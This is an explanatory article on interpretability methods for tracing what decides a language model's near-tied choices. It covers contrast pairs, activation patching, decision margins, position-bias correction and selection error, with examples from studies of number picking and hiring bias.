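# Finding what decides a language model's close choices: near-tied contrast pairs and activation patching

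## What a tie-break choice is, and how a model's choice can be traced inside it

A language model is a program that continues a text one small piece at a time. It scores every possible next piece and outputs one of the high-scoring ones. People now use these models to make decisions, including tie-break choices, where the merits of the options do not settle the answer but the model must still give one. For example, a model may be asked for a number between 1 and 30, when any integer in that range would do, or asked to pick one of two applicants with matching qualifications.

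A model's choice between near-equal options is often far from random. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, computed the probability that 18 lines of openly available models assign to each integer when a user asks for a random one. For the range 1 to 30, the instruction-tuned version of Google's gemma-3-4b (the version with extra training in following requests) gave 17 a probability of 1.000 when its reply already began with "Answer:". An even spread would give 17 a probability of one in thirty. The lean is milder in hiring, where more is at stake. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, tested 29 models across 177 occupations. They estimated that instruction-tuned models select female candidates 13% more often than otherwise identical male ones, Black candidates 8% more often than white ones, and disabled candidates 6%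 less often than non-disabled ones.

When the merits don't settle a choice, random sampling explains little of the model's preference, at least for numbers. The software around a model often draws the next piece of text at random, in proportion to the model's probabilities. But Ansari added up those probabilities instead of counting replies, so the lopsidedness was there before any draw took place. A common setting that cuts off unlikely continuations pushed the distribution further from uniform by a median of only 0.035, on a scale from 0 to nearly 1. Something in the model's computation therefore makes one answer more likely. Researchers can search for the cause in an openly available model, where they can inspect and alter every number in the computation.

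### How a model arrives at its answer

The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). The split differs from model to model. The number 17 may be one token in one model and a "1" followed by a "7" in another. A model that splits the number this way chooses between 17 and 15 at the second digit.

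Each token becomes a vector, a long list of numbers, and a stack of layers then revises that vector step by step. Gaperon, the model under study in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. The running vector at a token position is the residual stream. Every layer takes the current vector as input, computes an update and adds it back:

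vector after the layer = vector before the layer + attention output + MLP output

Attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head computes a weight for that position and every earlier one, then adds a transformed, weighted mixture of their vectors to the current position. One part of this computation determines which positions the information comes from, and another determines what information the head moves. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately. It consists of neurons, each of which computes a single number from the vector at that position and adds its own fixed vector, scaled by that number, to the residual stream. An activation is any of these internal values, whether a single neuron's number or a whole vector. A component is any part of the model that researchers can intervene on, such as a head, an MLP layer or a neuron.

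Because layers only add to the vector, the final vector equals the starting vector plus everything that the heads and MLPs contributed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, treats this as central because it lets researchers break an output down into contributions from single components. But models also rescale the vector at each layer, so the breakdown holds only if the researcher treats that rescaling as fixed for the given input. Later components also compute their updates from what earlier ones added, so a contribution that looks small in the sum can still have large later effects.

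Each position has access only to itself and earlier positions, so only the last position has access to the entire prompt. The model's answer begins there. A final step turns the vector at that position into one raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts logits into probabilities by raising the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total. For example, if a toy vocabulary has three tokens, "Jacob", "Dawn" and "the", with logits 2, 1 and 0, softmax gives them probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. If the logit of "Dawn" rises to 2, the two names tie at 47% each, and "the" gets 6%. A change of 0.1 in either name's logit would then decide which name is more likely. The difference between the two names' logits is the decision margin. When the margin changes sign, the model names the other option, which is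 called a flip.

### Features, and where to look for them

Knowing that a neuron shifted the margin is of limited use without knowing what the neuron responds to, which is why researchers study features. A feature is a direction or learned unit in the space of activations that tracks some property of the input or of the upcoming output. Projecting the residual stream onto a feature's direction gives a number that is high when the property is present and low when it is absent. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes a well-known feature in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that becomes active on references to the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages and on pictures of it. When researchers held that feature at ten times its normal maximum, the model described its own physical form as the bridge.

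Single neurons are the most convenient place to look because they are already there and easy to count, but many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond strongly to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction that is spread across many neurons and nearly perpendicular to the others. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents the sparse autoencoder as a remedy. A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network trained to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features out of many thousands. The hope is that each learned feature tracks one concept.

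A sparse autoencoder never reproduces the original activation exactly, and the leftover error has no interpretation. For this reason, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) returned to neurons in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* and found them more useful than their reputation suggests. With a good method for ranking neurons, around 200 of them in Llama 3.1 8B accounted for nearly all of the model's preference for the grammatically correct verb form. A set of sparse-autoencoder features of the same size did no better. But verb agreement has a right answer and can be tested with simple templates, so the result does not show that a lean towards one applicant would depend on so few neurons. Researchers still use directions, neurons and sparse-autoencoder features.

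Barez and colleagues reserve the word "feature" for structures that both predict a concept and causally affect its expression. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), which covers the claim that networks represent features as directions, uses the word more loosely for any concept that researchers try to measure or manipulate inside a model. The looser sense is more practical for studying tie-break choices, because the aim is to find out whether a feature affects the choice. Barez and colleagues also caution that a direction that steers a behaviour may be only one of several internal structures behind it.

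### Option pairs and contrast pairs

An option pair is the two alternatives that one prompt offers the model. A contrast pair is two prompts that differ in one controlled respect, so that researchers can compare the model's activations and choices across them.

A prompt from *Monocultural Biases* (2026), a study of automated hiring, describes a management vacancy at the City of Austin, gives short profiles of Dawn Behrens and Jacob Schultz, and ends the task with "Respond with applicant name only." Behrens and Schultz are the option pair. The researchers altered Schultz's profile to signal that he is an older white man. This prompt and an otherwise identical copy without the signal form a contrast pair, and both contain the same option pair.

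An option pair is near-tied when the decision margin between the two options is close to zero. Equally good options are not always near-tied. All thirty integers are equally good answers to the request for a number, yet gemma-3-4b clearly favors 17. Conversely, two applicants with quite different careers may get almost the same logit. *When Every Choice Is Correct* (Huang and Liu, 2026), a study of why one model answers 17 and not 15, therefore defines preference as how the model allocates probability among valid answers. Near-tied option pairs are useful because a small internal change can flip the answer, and a flip is easy to see.

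The contrast pair determines which question an experiment can answer. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate this with the sentence "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". If the second prompt is the same sentence about the Louvre, the experiment highlights the components that process the landmark. If it is an Italian translation, the experiment highlights the components that track the language. Neither experiment can detect components that respond only to what its two prompts share. In the hiring case, a pair that differs in the age signal can reveal how that signal reaches the answer, but it will miss any component that responds only to the job description.

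### Swapping an activation

The basic experiment, activation patching, runs the model three times. In the donor run, the model processes one prompt of the contrast pair, say the one in which Schultz appears older, and the researcher saves its activations. In the recipient run, the model processes the other prompt, which gives the ordinary margin for comparison. The patched run repeats the recipient prompt, but the researcher replaces the activation at one component and token position with the saved donor value and lets the rest of the computation proceed. If the margin moves towards its donor value, the replaced activation carries something that can affect the choice. Correlation cannot show this, because a researcher may be able to read an applicant's apparent age from an activation that differs reliably between the prompts where Schultz wins and those where he loses, even though nothing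 later in the network depends on it. Patching changes one activation and leaves the prompt alone, so any change in the margin must come from the patch.

### Three meanings of "driver"

Calling whatever moved the margin the "driver" of the choice can mean at least three different things, and evidence for one of them is often weak evidence for the others.

The weakest claim is that altering a component or feature, perhaps drastically, *can* change the model's choice. Holding the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its maximum is evidence for this kind of claim. It shows that the model's output is sensitive to the feature, but no ordinary text activates the feature that strongly.

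A stronger claim is that the feature *does* move the choice in ordinary runs, at the values it takes there. *Same Outcome, Different Readout* (2026) reports a case where the weaker claim, that the feature can move the choice, holds but the stronger one largely fails. It studies a direction associated with good and bad outcomes in a model that takes a series of actions. Adding a realistic amount of this direction changed 3.8% of the actions, against at most 1% for each of eight comparison directions, so it can move the choice. Telling the model in words about a good or bad outcome changed its behaviour much more. But removing the direction barely shrank the difference between the model's behaviour after good news and after bad news, from 0.313 to 0.303, so the announcement worked mostly through something else. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, build a set of tests around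 this distinction and separate four claims that reports of a "mechanism" tend to merge: that a feature tracks a concept, that altering it controls a behaviour, that its natural values suffice to produce the behaviour, and that the model uses it.

"Driver" can also mean the origin of the preference in training, which can be studied by comparing a base model, trained only to predict text, with its instruction-tuned successor. Ansari had 15 usable pairs, and in every one the tuned model's number choices were less uniform. Avoidance of round numbers appeared only after tuning. The probability of choosing 17 rose in ten pairs and fell in five, so the origin of that preference is less clear. Wang and colleagues compared ten matched pairs and found that the later training multiplied the advantage of female and of Black candidates by roughly five. Comparisons like these point to a stage of training,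 but they do not identify the component that carries the preference in the finished model. Finding that component would not explain why training produced the preference. Huang and Liu trace a number choice in some detail but leave its training origin open.

Patching and related methods test whether a component can change a choice and whether it does so in ordinary runs. Researchers first build option pairs on which the model is almost undecided, along with contrast pairs that vary one thing at a time. They measure the decision margin because it can shift even when the answer stays the same. They then use patching to narrow down which layers, positions and components affect the margin, and attribution methods to divide the effect among individual features. Next, they test whether the model uses a feature in ordinary runs by setting it only to values that occur on ordinary inputs. Finally,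 they test whether the effect extends to wordings, tasks and models not used in the search.

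## Building inputs on which the model is almost indifferent

A researcher can get near-tied option pairs in four ways: offer equally valid options, offer the same option more than once, match two candidates on everything except one attribute, or give the model a large number of choices and keep the pairs it splits almost evenly. Each method removes some reasons for a preference, and an experiment on the resulting pairs can only find the reasons that remain.

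### Equally valid options

The easiest method is to pick a task in which every option satisfies the request, such as naming a number in a range, so that the researcher doesn't have to judge which option is better. But equally valid options can differ in how familiar they are, how they split into tokens and how well they fit the wording of the prompt. When Huang and Liu asked for a number between 1 and 30, Alibaba's small open model Qwen3-4B assigned 79% of its probability among valid answers to 17, while the larger Qwen3-8B assigned 53% to 15 and 47% to 17. Because 15 and 17 are near-tied in the larger model but not in the smaller one, a researcher has to check each model separately.

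A model can strongly prefer one correct option over another. In *When Multiple Choices Are Correct*, Munot (2026) tested three "decision models", which return a probability for each listed option instead of writing text: TypeSafe AI's Jev, Liquid AI's d1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna Decisions. On lists with two or more correct options, the most and least probable correct options differed by 55 to 74 percentage points on average. One list asked which passages help to settle whether Maria Sharapova or Chanda Rubin is older. Both players' passages are needed because each contains only one of the birth dates, yet all three models gave Rubin's a probability above 0.90 and Sharapova's one below 0.10. When Munot replaced the names, dates and places with invented ones, GPT-6 Luna Decisions switched to the other player's passage, so its preference had depended on details irrelevant to the task.

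A prompt can also state that the options are tied. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026) studies models that stand in for a described user, and a description may include, for instance, that the user is indifferent between vivid and muted finishes. Giving the options equal expected values is a weaker method, because the user may still prefer one. In one of the study's prompts, two sales regions have the same expected volume, but one is steady and the other erratic, and the user is described as preferring stable options. The study also asks about alternatives in different ways: one forces a choice, one includes an answer for indifference, and one only asks what the description states. Comparing the responses can show whether a model that picks a side missed the stated indifference or picked a side despite it.

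### Identical options

If every slot holds the same option, content cannot explain a preference. Only the slot, the label and chance remain.

In *Maya a1*, Khan and Logesh (2026) ran this test on Laya, a decision model with 421 million parameters that computes one score per slot and generates no text. They gave all the options the same description and assigned the letter labels to slots at random, so that they could measure the effects of slot and letter separately. With 12 options, an even split would give each slot 8.3%, but Laya gave its most likely slot 18% and its least likely slot 4%, a ratio of almost five. With three options, the ratio was only 1.3. Laya was also biased towards certain letters. This bias was about as large as the slot bias with three options, and a little over half as large with 12.

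The order of the options mattered most on the questions where Laya was least sure. Khan and Logesh presented 951 ordinary questions with right answers, each in several orders, and Laya's answer changed with the order on 25.8% of them. The rate was 54% in the least confident third of questions and 8% in the most confident third. Retraining with shuffled options cut the overall rate to 7.2%, but when the retrained model was given 12 identical options, its most likely slot still got 2.2 times the probability of its least likely one. A model can therefore do well on an order test with ordinary questions and still have a position bias large enough to decide a tie.

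Munot found larger leans in the three commercial decision models. Each list held five copies of one correct option and was run in all five rotations. The copies differed only in a random ID, which was needed because the services reject exact duplicates. The gap between the most and least probable copy averaged 17 to 79 percentage points, depending on the model and dataset. Liquid d1 and GPT-6 Luna Decisions chose the first copy in 76% to 98% of their answers, compared with 20% for an even split. Jev's lean was weaker and changed direction between tasks. It chose the first copy 66% of the time on question-answering passages but the last copy 56% of the time on legal cases. A position correction estimated on one task may therefore be wrong for another.

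The effect does not always appear when a model is allowed to answer "Tie". *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (Zhao, Wang and Chen, 2026) used language models to judge paired answers and included a control in which both answers were the same plain text. Claude Sonnet 4.6 returned a tie in all 1,200 comparisons, and DeepSeek V4-Flash in all 400. The decision models, by contrast, had to divide their probability among the slots. A tie verdict shows that "Tie" beat both "A" and "B", but not whether the logits for "A" and "B" were equal. To see which way a model leans, the researcher has to force a choice or read the logits directly.

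### When order decides between different options

Slots can also settle choices between options that differ in content. Laurito and colleagues reported in 2025 that language models choosing between two descriptions of the same product, paper or film tend to pick the one written by a language model, a tendency they named "AI-AI bias". Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, re-examined their public records. The models had judged each pair in both orders, so the items can be sorted by whether a model picked the same text both times, which means content decided the choice, or the same slot, which means order did.

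In the four groups of comparisons that Żatuchin broke down in this way, order decided about 42% of the items. Across all 27 runs with usable position records, the median was 40% and the range 8% to 84%. The favored position also varied between runs. In one, GPT-3.5 took the second of two film summaries about nine times in ten, while in another, Llama 3.1 70B took the first of two product descriptions 92% of the time. All of these models are several generations old, so the percentages may not hold for current ones.

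A model that always picks the first slot scores exactly 50% for each option when the researcher averages the two orders, so its average looks the same as a real near-tie. Averaging can also make a clear preference look weaker. Llama 3.1 70B chose its own product descriptions over human ones in 63% of all trials, but in 83% of the items where content rather than position decided the choice.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, argue instead that always answering "A" is how a model expresses indifference when the prompt forces a choice. In their example, GPT-4o answers "A" in both orders when the options are $3,000 and a car. It picks the money in both orders if the sum rises to $10,000, and the car in both orders if the sum falls to $1,000. Their main evidence is that averaging over the two orders improved predictions of held-out choices. But the model could give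 the same answers because of a constant bias towards "A" that only a large enough difference in content can overcome, without using "A" to express indifference. Both accounts imply that the model's preference between $3,000 and the car is weak compared with the effect of position. In either case, the researcher should run every pair in both orders, as *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) does for choices between tasks, and keep the two results separate so that the decision margin can later be split into a content part and a position part.

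### Matched candidates

The third method keeps the options realistic and varies one attribute. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) generated 100 résumés for Singaporean job advertisements and made 40 variants of each. The variants differed only in a section on languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies, which hinted at one of four ethnicities and at a gender. Eighteen models then compared each variant with a neutral version, in both orders. None of the hints was relevant to the job, so an unbiased model should prefer each variant half the time.

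The neutral version leaves out that section, so the two résumés also differ in length and in how much information they give the employer. Tan and colleagues omitted it because almost any language or hobby carries some social association. Padding the shorter résumé would not have been neutral either. When Zhao and colleagues added words without substance to one of two otherwise equivalent answers, the padded answer lost 92% to 99.8% of comparisons, depending on the judge. A better control is to compare two variants that both contain the section, or to compare how often each group's variants beat the same neutral résumé. The effect of having the section then largely cancels out.

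It is also hard to vary only one attribute. In the résumés, most of the ethnic signal came from the languages an applicant speaks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.972 out of 1 at inferring ethnicity from the full section, but only 0.130 once the languages were also removed. But speaking Malay or Tamil is also a skill, and an employer might value it even if the advertisement doesn't ask for it. If a model prefers one variant, we can't tell from the comparison alone whether it responded to the implied ethnicity or to the language skill.

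### Pairs found by search

The last method uses the model's own choices to find near-ties, without assuming which options ought to tie. The researcher collects many forced choices between options from a pool and uses them to assign each option a utility, a number on a single scale that summarises how readily the model chooses that option. The researcher then keeps pairs with similar utilities.

*How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) traces the usual way of fitting such a scale to Thurstone's law of comparative judgment of 1927. In a Thurstonian model, the utility of an option varies from one occasion to the next. It follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and on each occasion the option with the higher value wins. If the two values are independent, the probability that A wins is

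P(A over B) = Φ((μA − μB) / √(σA² + σB²))

Φ(z) is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below z, so Φ(0) is 0.5 and Φ(1) is about 0.84. If every option has the same σ, the denominator is the same for all pairs, and the researcher can choose units in which it equals 1. The formula then becomes

P(A over B) = Φ(μA − μB)

*Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) instead sets each σ to 1, which makes the denominator √2. The fitted utilities are then √2 times larger, but the probabilities are the same.

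Suppose, with invented counts, that a model picks a kayak over a horse in 79 of 100 trials and a parrot over a horse in 77 of 100. Only differences in utility matter, so we can set the horse's utility to 0. Since Φ(0.81) is 0.79 and Φ(0.74) is 0.77, the kayak's utility is 0.81 and the parrot's is 0.74. The predicted probability that the kayak beats the parrot is Φ(0.07), or about 53%, so the two are a candidate near-tie even though the model has never compared them. With hundreds of options, a program searches for the utilities that make the whole set of observed choices most probable.

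Mazeika and colleagues used a pool of 500 outcomes, which gives 124,750 possible pairs, too many to test one by one. They began with a random set of pairs and fitted the statistical model. They then repeatedly selected untested pairs whose fitted means were close and whose options had appeared in few comparisons, put those pairs to the language model and fitted the statistical model again. They wanted an accurate scale from fewer queries, and when one option is clearly preferred, the answer is predictable and adds little information. The same procedure can also be used to find near-ties. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* collected 12,500 comparisons among 500 concepts in a similar way, about a tenth of the possible pairs.

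A researcher who uses the full formula should check σ as well as μ. If two options have means 0.5 apart but each has a σ of 3, the predicted probability is about 55%, close to the probability for the kayak and the parrot. With σ this large, the model is inconsistent about both options, which is different from valuing them almost equally.

A good overall fit is weak evidence about the closest pairs. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), all 28 fitted scales predicted more than 85% of held-out choices. Most of those correct predictions can come from pairs that are far apart on the scale, since no scale can predict a true toss-up much better than half the time. The study then used pairs with a wide gap, with one option from the top third of the ranking and one from the bottom third.

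Equal ratings are a poor guide to near-indifference when the model rates each option on its own, as Landesberg (2026) shows in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*. GPT-5 scored answers from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values, so many pairs tied. In 3,662 of the tied pairs, the reference scores favoured one answer. When GPT-5 compared the answers in these pairs directly, it picked a winner 97.9% of the time, and 78.5% of its verdicts agreed with the reference, so most of these ties came from the coarse scale.

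Searching for near-ties gives almost no control over what the options contain. A kayak and a parrot differ in many ways, and their utilities may be close only because several unrelated considerations cancel out. The tie may also depend on the wording. Mazeika and colleagues found that utilities correlated strongly across languages, phrasings and option labels. But a correlation over hundreds of outcomes with widely spread utilities can stay high even when outcomes with similar utilities swap order, and those are the outcomes that a search for near-ties selects.

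### From an option pair to a contrast pair

The researcher turns a near-tied option pair into a contrast pair by writing a second version of the prompt with one property changed. For example, the number study changes only the range in the request. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* keeps its writing task fixed and changes only what a sponsor will fund if the entry wins.

The two prompts should also have the same number of tokens, with matching words in the same positions. If the changed word is one token longer in the donor prompt, every later position is off by one, and the researcher may paste the activation for "a" over the activation for "car". Changing $1,000 to $10,000 could cause this in some models, while changing $1,000 to $9,000 alters only one digit and is more likely to keep the prompts aligned. When the lengths have to differ, the researcher can count positions from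 the end of the prompt and patch only the text after the change, which is identical in both versions.

Aligning two prompts can make them less natural. Filler words can make the prompts equally long, but Zhao and colleagues found that padding can itself decide the choice. An odd phrase may also activate components that play no role in ordinary prompts. A substitute word with the same number of tokens is therefore usually better than padding the shorter prompt. For testing the effect of position, the obvious contrast is to swap the two options. This keeps every word the same, but it preserves the alignment only if the options have the same number of tokens.

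The two prompts can lie on opposite sides of the tie. For GPT-4o, the car against $1,000 and the car against $10,000 would be such a pair, since the tie lies somewhere between those sums. GPT-4o's internal activations are not public, so researchers would have to find the corresponding sums for an open model. The two runs then give different answers and clearly different margins, which makes it easy to see whether a patch has transferred the difference from one run to the other. But such a large change in the sum is a strong reason to switch. The experiment therefore traces how the sum affects the answer, which may have little to do with what settles the choice at $3,000.

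Or both prompts can stay near the tie, say $3,000 and $3,100. This is closer to the question of what tips an even choice, but the two margins may be almost the same, leaving little difference for a patch to transfer. Flips also mean less here, because almost any disturbance can cause one, including a patch of an irrelevant component. The researcher therefore also needs to compare the margin change with the changes from patching other components. It's better to search the network first with pairs on opposite sides of the tie, then use pairs near it to check whether the components found also matter when the choice is close.

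### Selection error

In all these methods, the researcher keeps some pairs and discards others, and this selection can distort later results. Suppose a model's true rate of choosing A over B is 70%, and the researcher samples ten answers. There is a 34% chance that the model will choose A four, five or six times, which makes the pair look like a near-tie. Suppose it chooses A five times, so the researcher keeps the pair, applies an intervention that has no effect, and samples ten more answers. The model will choose A seven times on average, so the intervention will seem to have raised A's share by 20 percentage points.

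Some measurements are much noisier than the number of samples suggests. Żatuchin found that GPT-3.5 chose the first-listed text 11% of the time in one run of a comparison and 49% of the time in another run of the same comparison that day. A researcher with only the second run would have concluded that the model favored neither position. This case was unusual, and most repeated runs agreed closely on how often the model chose the model-written text.

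Reading the logits directly removes the randomness of sampled answers, so a fixed prompt gives almost the same margin every time. But the margin also depends on how the question is worded. If a researcher tries 50 wordings and keeps the one with the margin nearest zero, the next wording they try will probably have a margin further from zero. Taking more samples from the chosen prompt won't reveal this.

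Keeping pairs because an intervention flipped them leads to a similar error. The flip rate among those pairs is 100% by construction. They are also the pairs that happened to start closest to the tie or to be affected most by the intervention, so its average effect is larger on them than on pairs in general. Huang and Liu chose the prompt for their detailed study after seeing an internal edit change its answer from 17 to 15. On a new prompt, the same edit still affected the probabilities, but the answer stayed at 17.

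The remedy is to select pairs on one sample and measure them on another. The researcher sets the cutoff for a near-tie in advance, chooses the pairs using one set of wordings and sampled answers, and then measures the margin again on new wordings, in both orders, with and without the intervention. The margin without the intervention has to be remeasured because the value used to select a pair is more likely than a new measurement to be too close to zero. To estimate how often an intervention causes flips, the researcher has to apply it to every pair that met the cutoff, including those that did not flip the first time. Some pairs will not be near-tied in the second sample, but they have to stay in the analysis because dropping them would again select on a noisy measurement.

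## Measuring how close the choice is

For each near-tied pair of options, the decision margin measures how close the choice is and how far an intervention moves it.

### From margin to probability

Call the options A and B, with logits z_A and z_B. The decision margin is

m = z_A − z_B

Softmax makes each option's probability proportional to e raised to its logit, so A is e^m times as likely as B. The margin is therefore the natural logarithm of the odds, and its unit is the nat. It does not depend on the logits of other tokens, and adding the same constant to every logit leaves it unchanged. If p is A's share of the probability that the two options receive together, then

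p = e^(z_A) / (e^(z_A) + e^(z_B)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m))

where the second step divides top and bottom by e^(z_A). A margin of 0 gives A 50%, a margin of 1 nat gives it 73%, and a margin of 3 nats gives it 95%.

The slope of this curve is

dp/dm = p(1 − p) = 1/4 − (p − 1/2)²

The slope is largest at the tie, where a small change in the margin moves p by a quarter of that change. It falls towards zero as p approaches 0 or 1.

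Suppose an intervention lowers the margin by 0.5 nat. If the margin starts at 0.2, p falls from 0.55 to 0.43 and the model's preferred answer flips. If it starts at 5, p falls from 0.993 to 0.989 and the answer stays the same. The intervention is equally strong in both cases, but the change in probability is almost 30 times larger in the first.

The number of flips therefore depends on how close the pairs were to a tie as well as on how strong the cause was. Huang and Liu, for example, raised one neuron's activation by the same amount in 18 prompts that asked for a number between 1 and 30. The margin of 17 over 15 fell in all 18, by 0.284 nat on average, but the most probable answer changed in only one. That prompt started 0.390 nat from the tie, while the median distance was 19.775 nats. Counting only flips would miss the neuron's effect in the other 17 prompts.

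Flips are still worth reporting because users see the answer, not the margin. But researchers should also report the starting margins and the average signed change in nats, so that readers can tell whether a flip came from a strong cause or a small starting margin.

The margin also suits the way the model computes its answer. In *For What Reason?*, Bhattacharyya and Wein (2026) write the margin as the dot product of the final residual-stream vector and a fixed direction, the output vector of one answer token minus that of the other. If the final rescaling stays the same, a component that adds a given vector to the residual stream directly changes the margin by the same number of nats, whatever the margin was before. Its effect on the probability also depends on everything else added to the stream.

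The same effect in nats can be large for one model and small for another, however. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, had models choose between pairs of investment portfolios and estimated how the margin responded to risk and return. With their measure of risk held fixed, an extra percentage point of expected return added about 1.5 nats in Google's Gemma 4 31B but only 0.04 in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. An effect of 0.5 nat is equivalent to about a third of a percentage point of return in Gemma and about 13 points in Llama. Before comparing effects across models, a researcher should check how large each model's margins usually are.

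### Separating content from position

When the prompt lists the options in labelled slots, the margin combines a preference between the options with a preference between the slots. Running the prompt in both orders separates them. Let m1 be the logit of slot A minus the logit of slot B when the kayak is in slot A and the parrot in slot B, and let m2 be the same difference after they swap places. If c is the preference for the kayak and b the preference for slot A, then m1 = b + c and m2 = b − c, so

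content: c = (m1 − m2)/2

slot or label bias: b = (m1 + m2)/2

Suppose m1 is 0.9 and m2 is 0.5. The content margin is 0.2 in favor of the kayak, and the bias is 0.7 in favor of slot A. Both margins are positive, so the model names slot A both times, and we can't tell from its answers whether it prefers the kayak. In general, the model names the same slot in both orders whenever the bias is larger than the content margin.

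Buchanan and Foster's results fit this rule. They ran seven open models on three kinds of menu, each in both orders. When one portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk, the models never chose the same slot in both orders in 1,260 comparisons. They did so in 14% of comparisons when one portfolio offered more return for more risk, and in 42% when the two portfolios had equal utility on the scale fitted to each model's choices. The average size of the content margin fell from 6.1 to 4.2 to 1.8 nats across the three kinds of menu. The last value shows that two options can tie on a fitted utility scale without being nearly tied in the logits.

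Averaging margins across the two orders works better than averaging probabilities. If the order bias is 5 nats and the content margin is 1 nat, the kayak gets 99.8% in one order and 1.8% in the other, and the average of 51% looks like a near-tie. The margins in the two orders are 6 and −4 nats, and their average is the content margin of 1 nat, which corresponds to 73%.

The same method extends to longer lists. *AnyJev Technical Report* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that reads choices from a model's next-token probabilities. For K options, it runs K prompts, shifting the list by one slot each time so that every option occupies every slot once. It then averages each option's log-probability across the prompts. If each logit is the sum of a content term and a slot term, the slot terms add the same amount to every option's average, so the averages differ only because of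 content.

This additive assumption is only approximately true. Across 11 models, reversing a list of 20 options changed the answer on about a third of items before the correction, and on 14% and 18% of items after it in the two tasks tested. With two options, the correction reduced the share of changed answers from 18% to zero, but this was guaranteed because both listings produce the same two prompts. For the same reason, the formulas for c and b always give values for a pair, even if the order changes how the model processes the options.

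The bias term can also vary between pairs. In Qwen3-8B, Buchanan and Foster estimated an average bias of 0.3 nat towards the first slot on one set of menus and about 1 nat towards the second slot on randomly drawn menus. A researcher should therefore measure the bias for each pair rather than subtract one correction from all of them.

The bias term b combines the effect of coming first with the effect of the label "A". To separate them, the researcher can repeat both orders with the labels reversed, so that the first option is labeled "B". *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026), which studies lists of up to 160 candidates, found that models still favored early candidates after the numbering was reversed, so order mattered more than the numbers. This may not hold for short lists, since Khan and Logesh found that both position and letter had an effect in Laya.

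When only a model's answers are available, forced placement gives a cruder version of the split. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) tests whether models can pick the correct answer to a legal question from the options alone, and moves that answer through all four slots. A model that responds only to the slot averages exactly 25% accuracy, however strong its bias. Amazon's Nova Pro had a real slot preference but averaged 27.1%, too close to 25% to show any use of content.

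The same formulas can split an intervention's effect into a change in bias and a change in content margin, using the change it makes to the margin in each order. For example, a patch that adds 0.3 nat to slot A in both orders changes the bias by 0.3 nat and leaves the content margin unchanged. The split matters because some components favor one answer regardless of the input. Bhattacharyya and Wein asked Llama 3 8B to fill a blank with "able" or "unable". The attention outputs of several layers tended to favor "unable" whichever word was correct, while those of several others mostly favored "able".

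### Why normalised scores fail near the tie

Patching studies usually divide the effect by the gap between the two unpatched runs:

score = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Each term is a decision margin. "Clean" refers to the donor run and "corrupted" to the recipient run, names that come from tasks with a right answer. A score of 0 means the patch left the margin unchanged, and a score of 1 means it moved the margin to the donor's value. Dividing by the gap between the donor and recipient margins makes pairs with different gaps comparable, which is useful when the gaps are large.

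Near a tie, the gap can be almost as small as the measurement error. An error of 0.05 nat in the patched margin is 0.4% of a gap of 12 nats but 12.5% of a gap of 0.4. Suppose the recipient's margin is −0.1, the donor's is 0.3, and the patch brings the margin to 0.1. The score is 0.5, but an error of 0.05 would make it 0.375 or 0.625. Errors in the other two margins add to the uncertainty. If the gap is only 0.05, its measured sign may be wrong, which would also flip the sign of the score.

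Averaging scores over many pairs does not solve the problem, because one tiny gap can dominate the average. Suppose a patch moves the margin by 1.2 nats in nine pairs with gaps of 12, and by 0.2 nats in a tenth pair with a gap of 0.04. The first nine scores are 0.1 and the last is 5, so the average is 0.59. Dividing the total movement by the total gap gives 0.10, which describes most of the pairs better but barely reflects the near-tied one.

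*Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) replaces a gap of exactly zero with 1 to prevent division by zero. But it leaves a gap of 0.001 unchanged, and dividing by that multiplies any error by a thousand. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) drops pairs with small gaps, keeping 229 of 256 in one task. Dropping them is reasonable when near-ties are a nuisance, but here they are the pairs being studied.

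Researchers also have to judge the gap against the model's scale. In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) studied two reward models, which score replies so that other models can learn from the scores. The average difference between the better and the worse reply was between 4.5 and 9.4 in one model, depending on the kind of reply, and between 0.02 and 0.10 in the other. An error of 0.01 would be negligible in the first model but 10% to 50% of the gap in the second. The second model may use a smaller scale, with smaller errors to match, so researchers have to measure the error in each model before deciding whether the gap is large enough to divide by. For near-tied pairs, it's safer to report the change in nats alongside the gap.

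### Longer answers and more than two options

If each answer is a single token, the margin is the difference between two logits. If an answer has several tokens, its log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, each conditioned on the tokens before it. For example, if a model splits numbers into digits, the margin between 17 and 15 comes almost entirely from comparing 7 with 5 after the shared 1, which contributes nothing. The margin between 17 and 23 also depends on the first digit.

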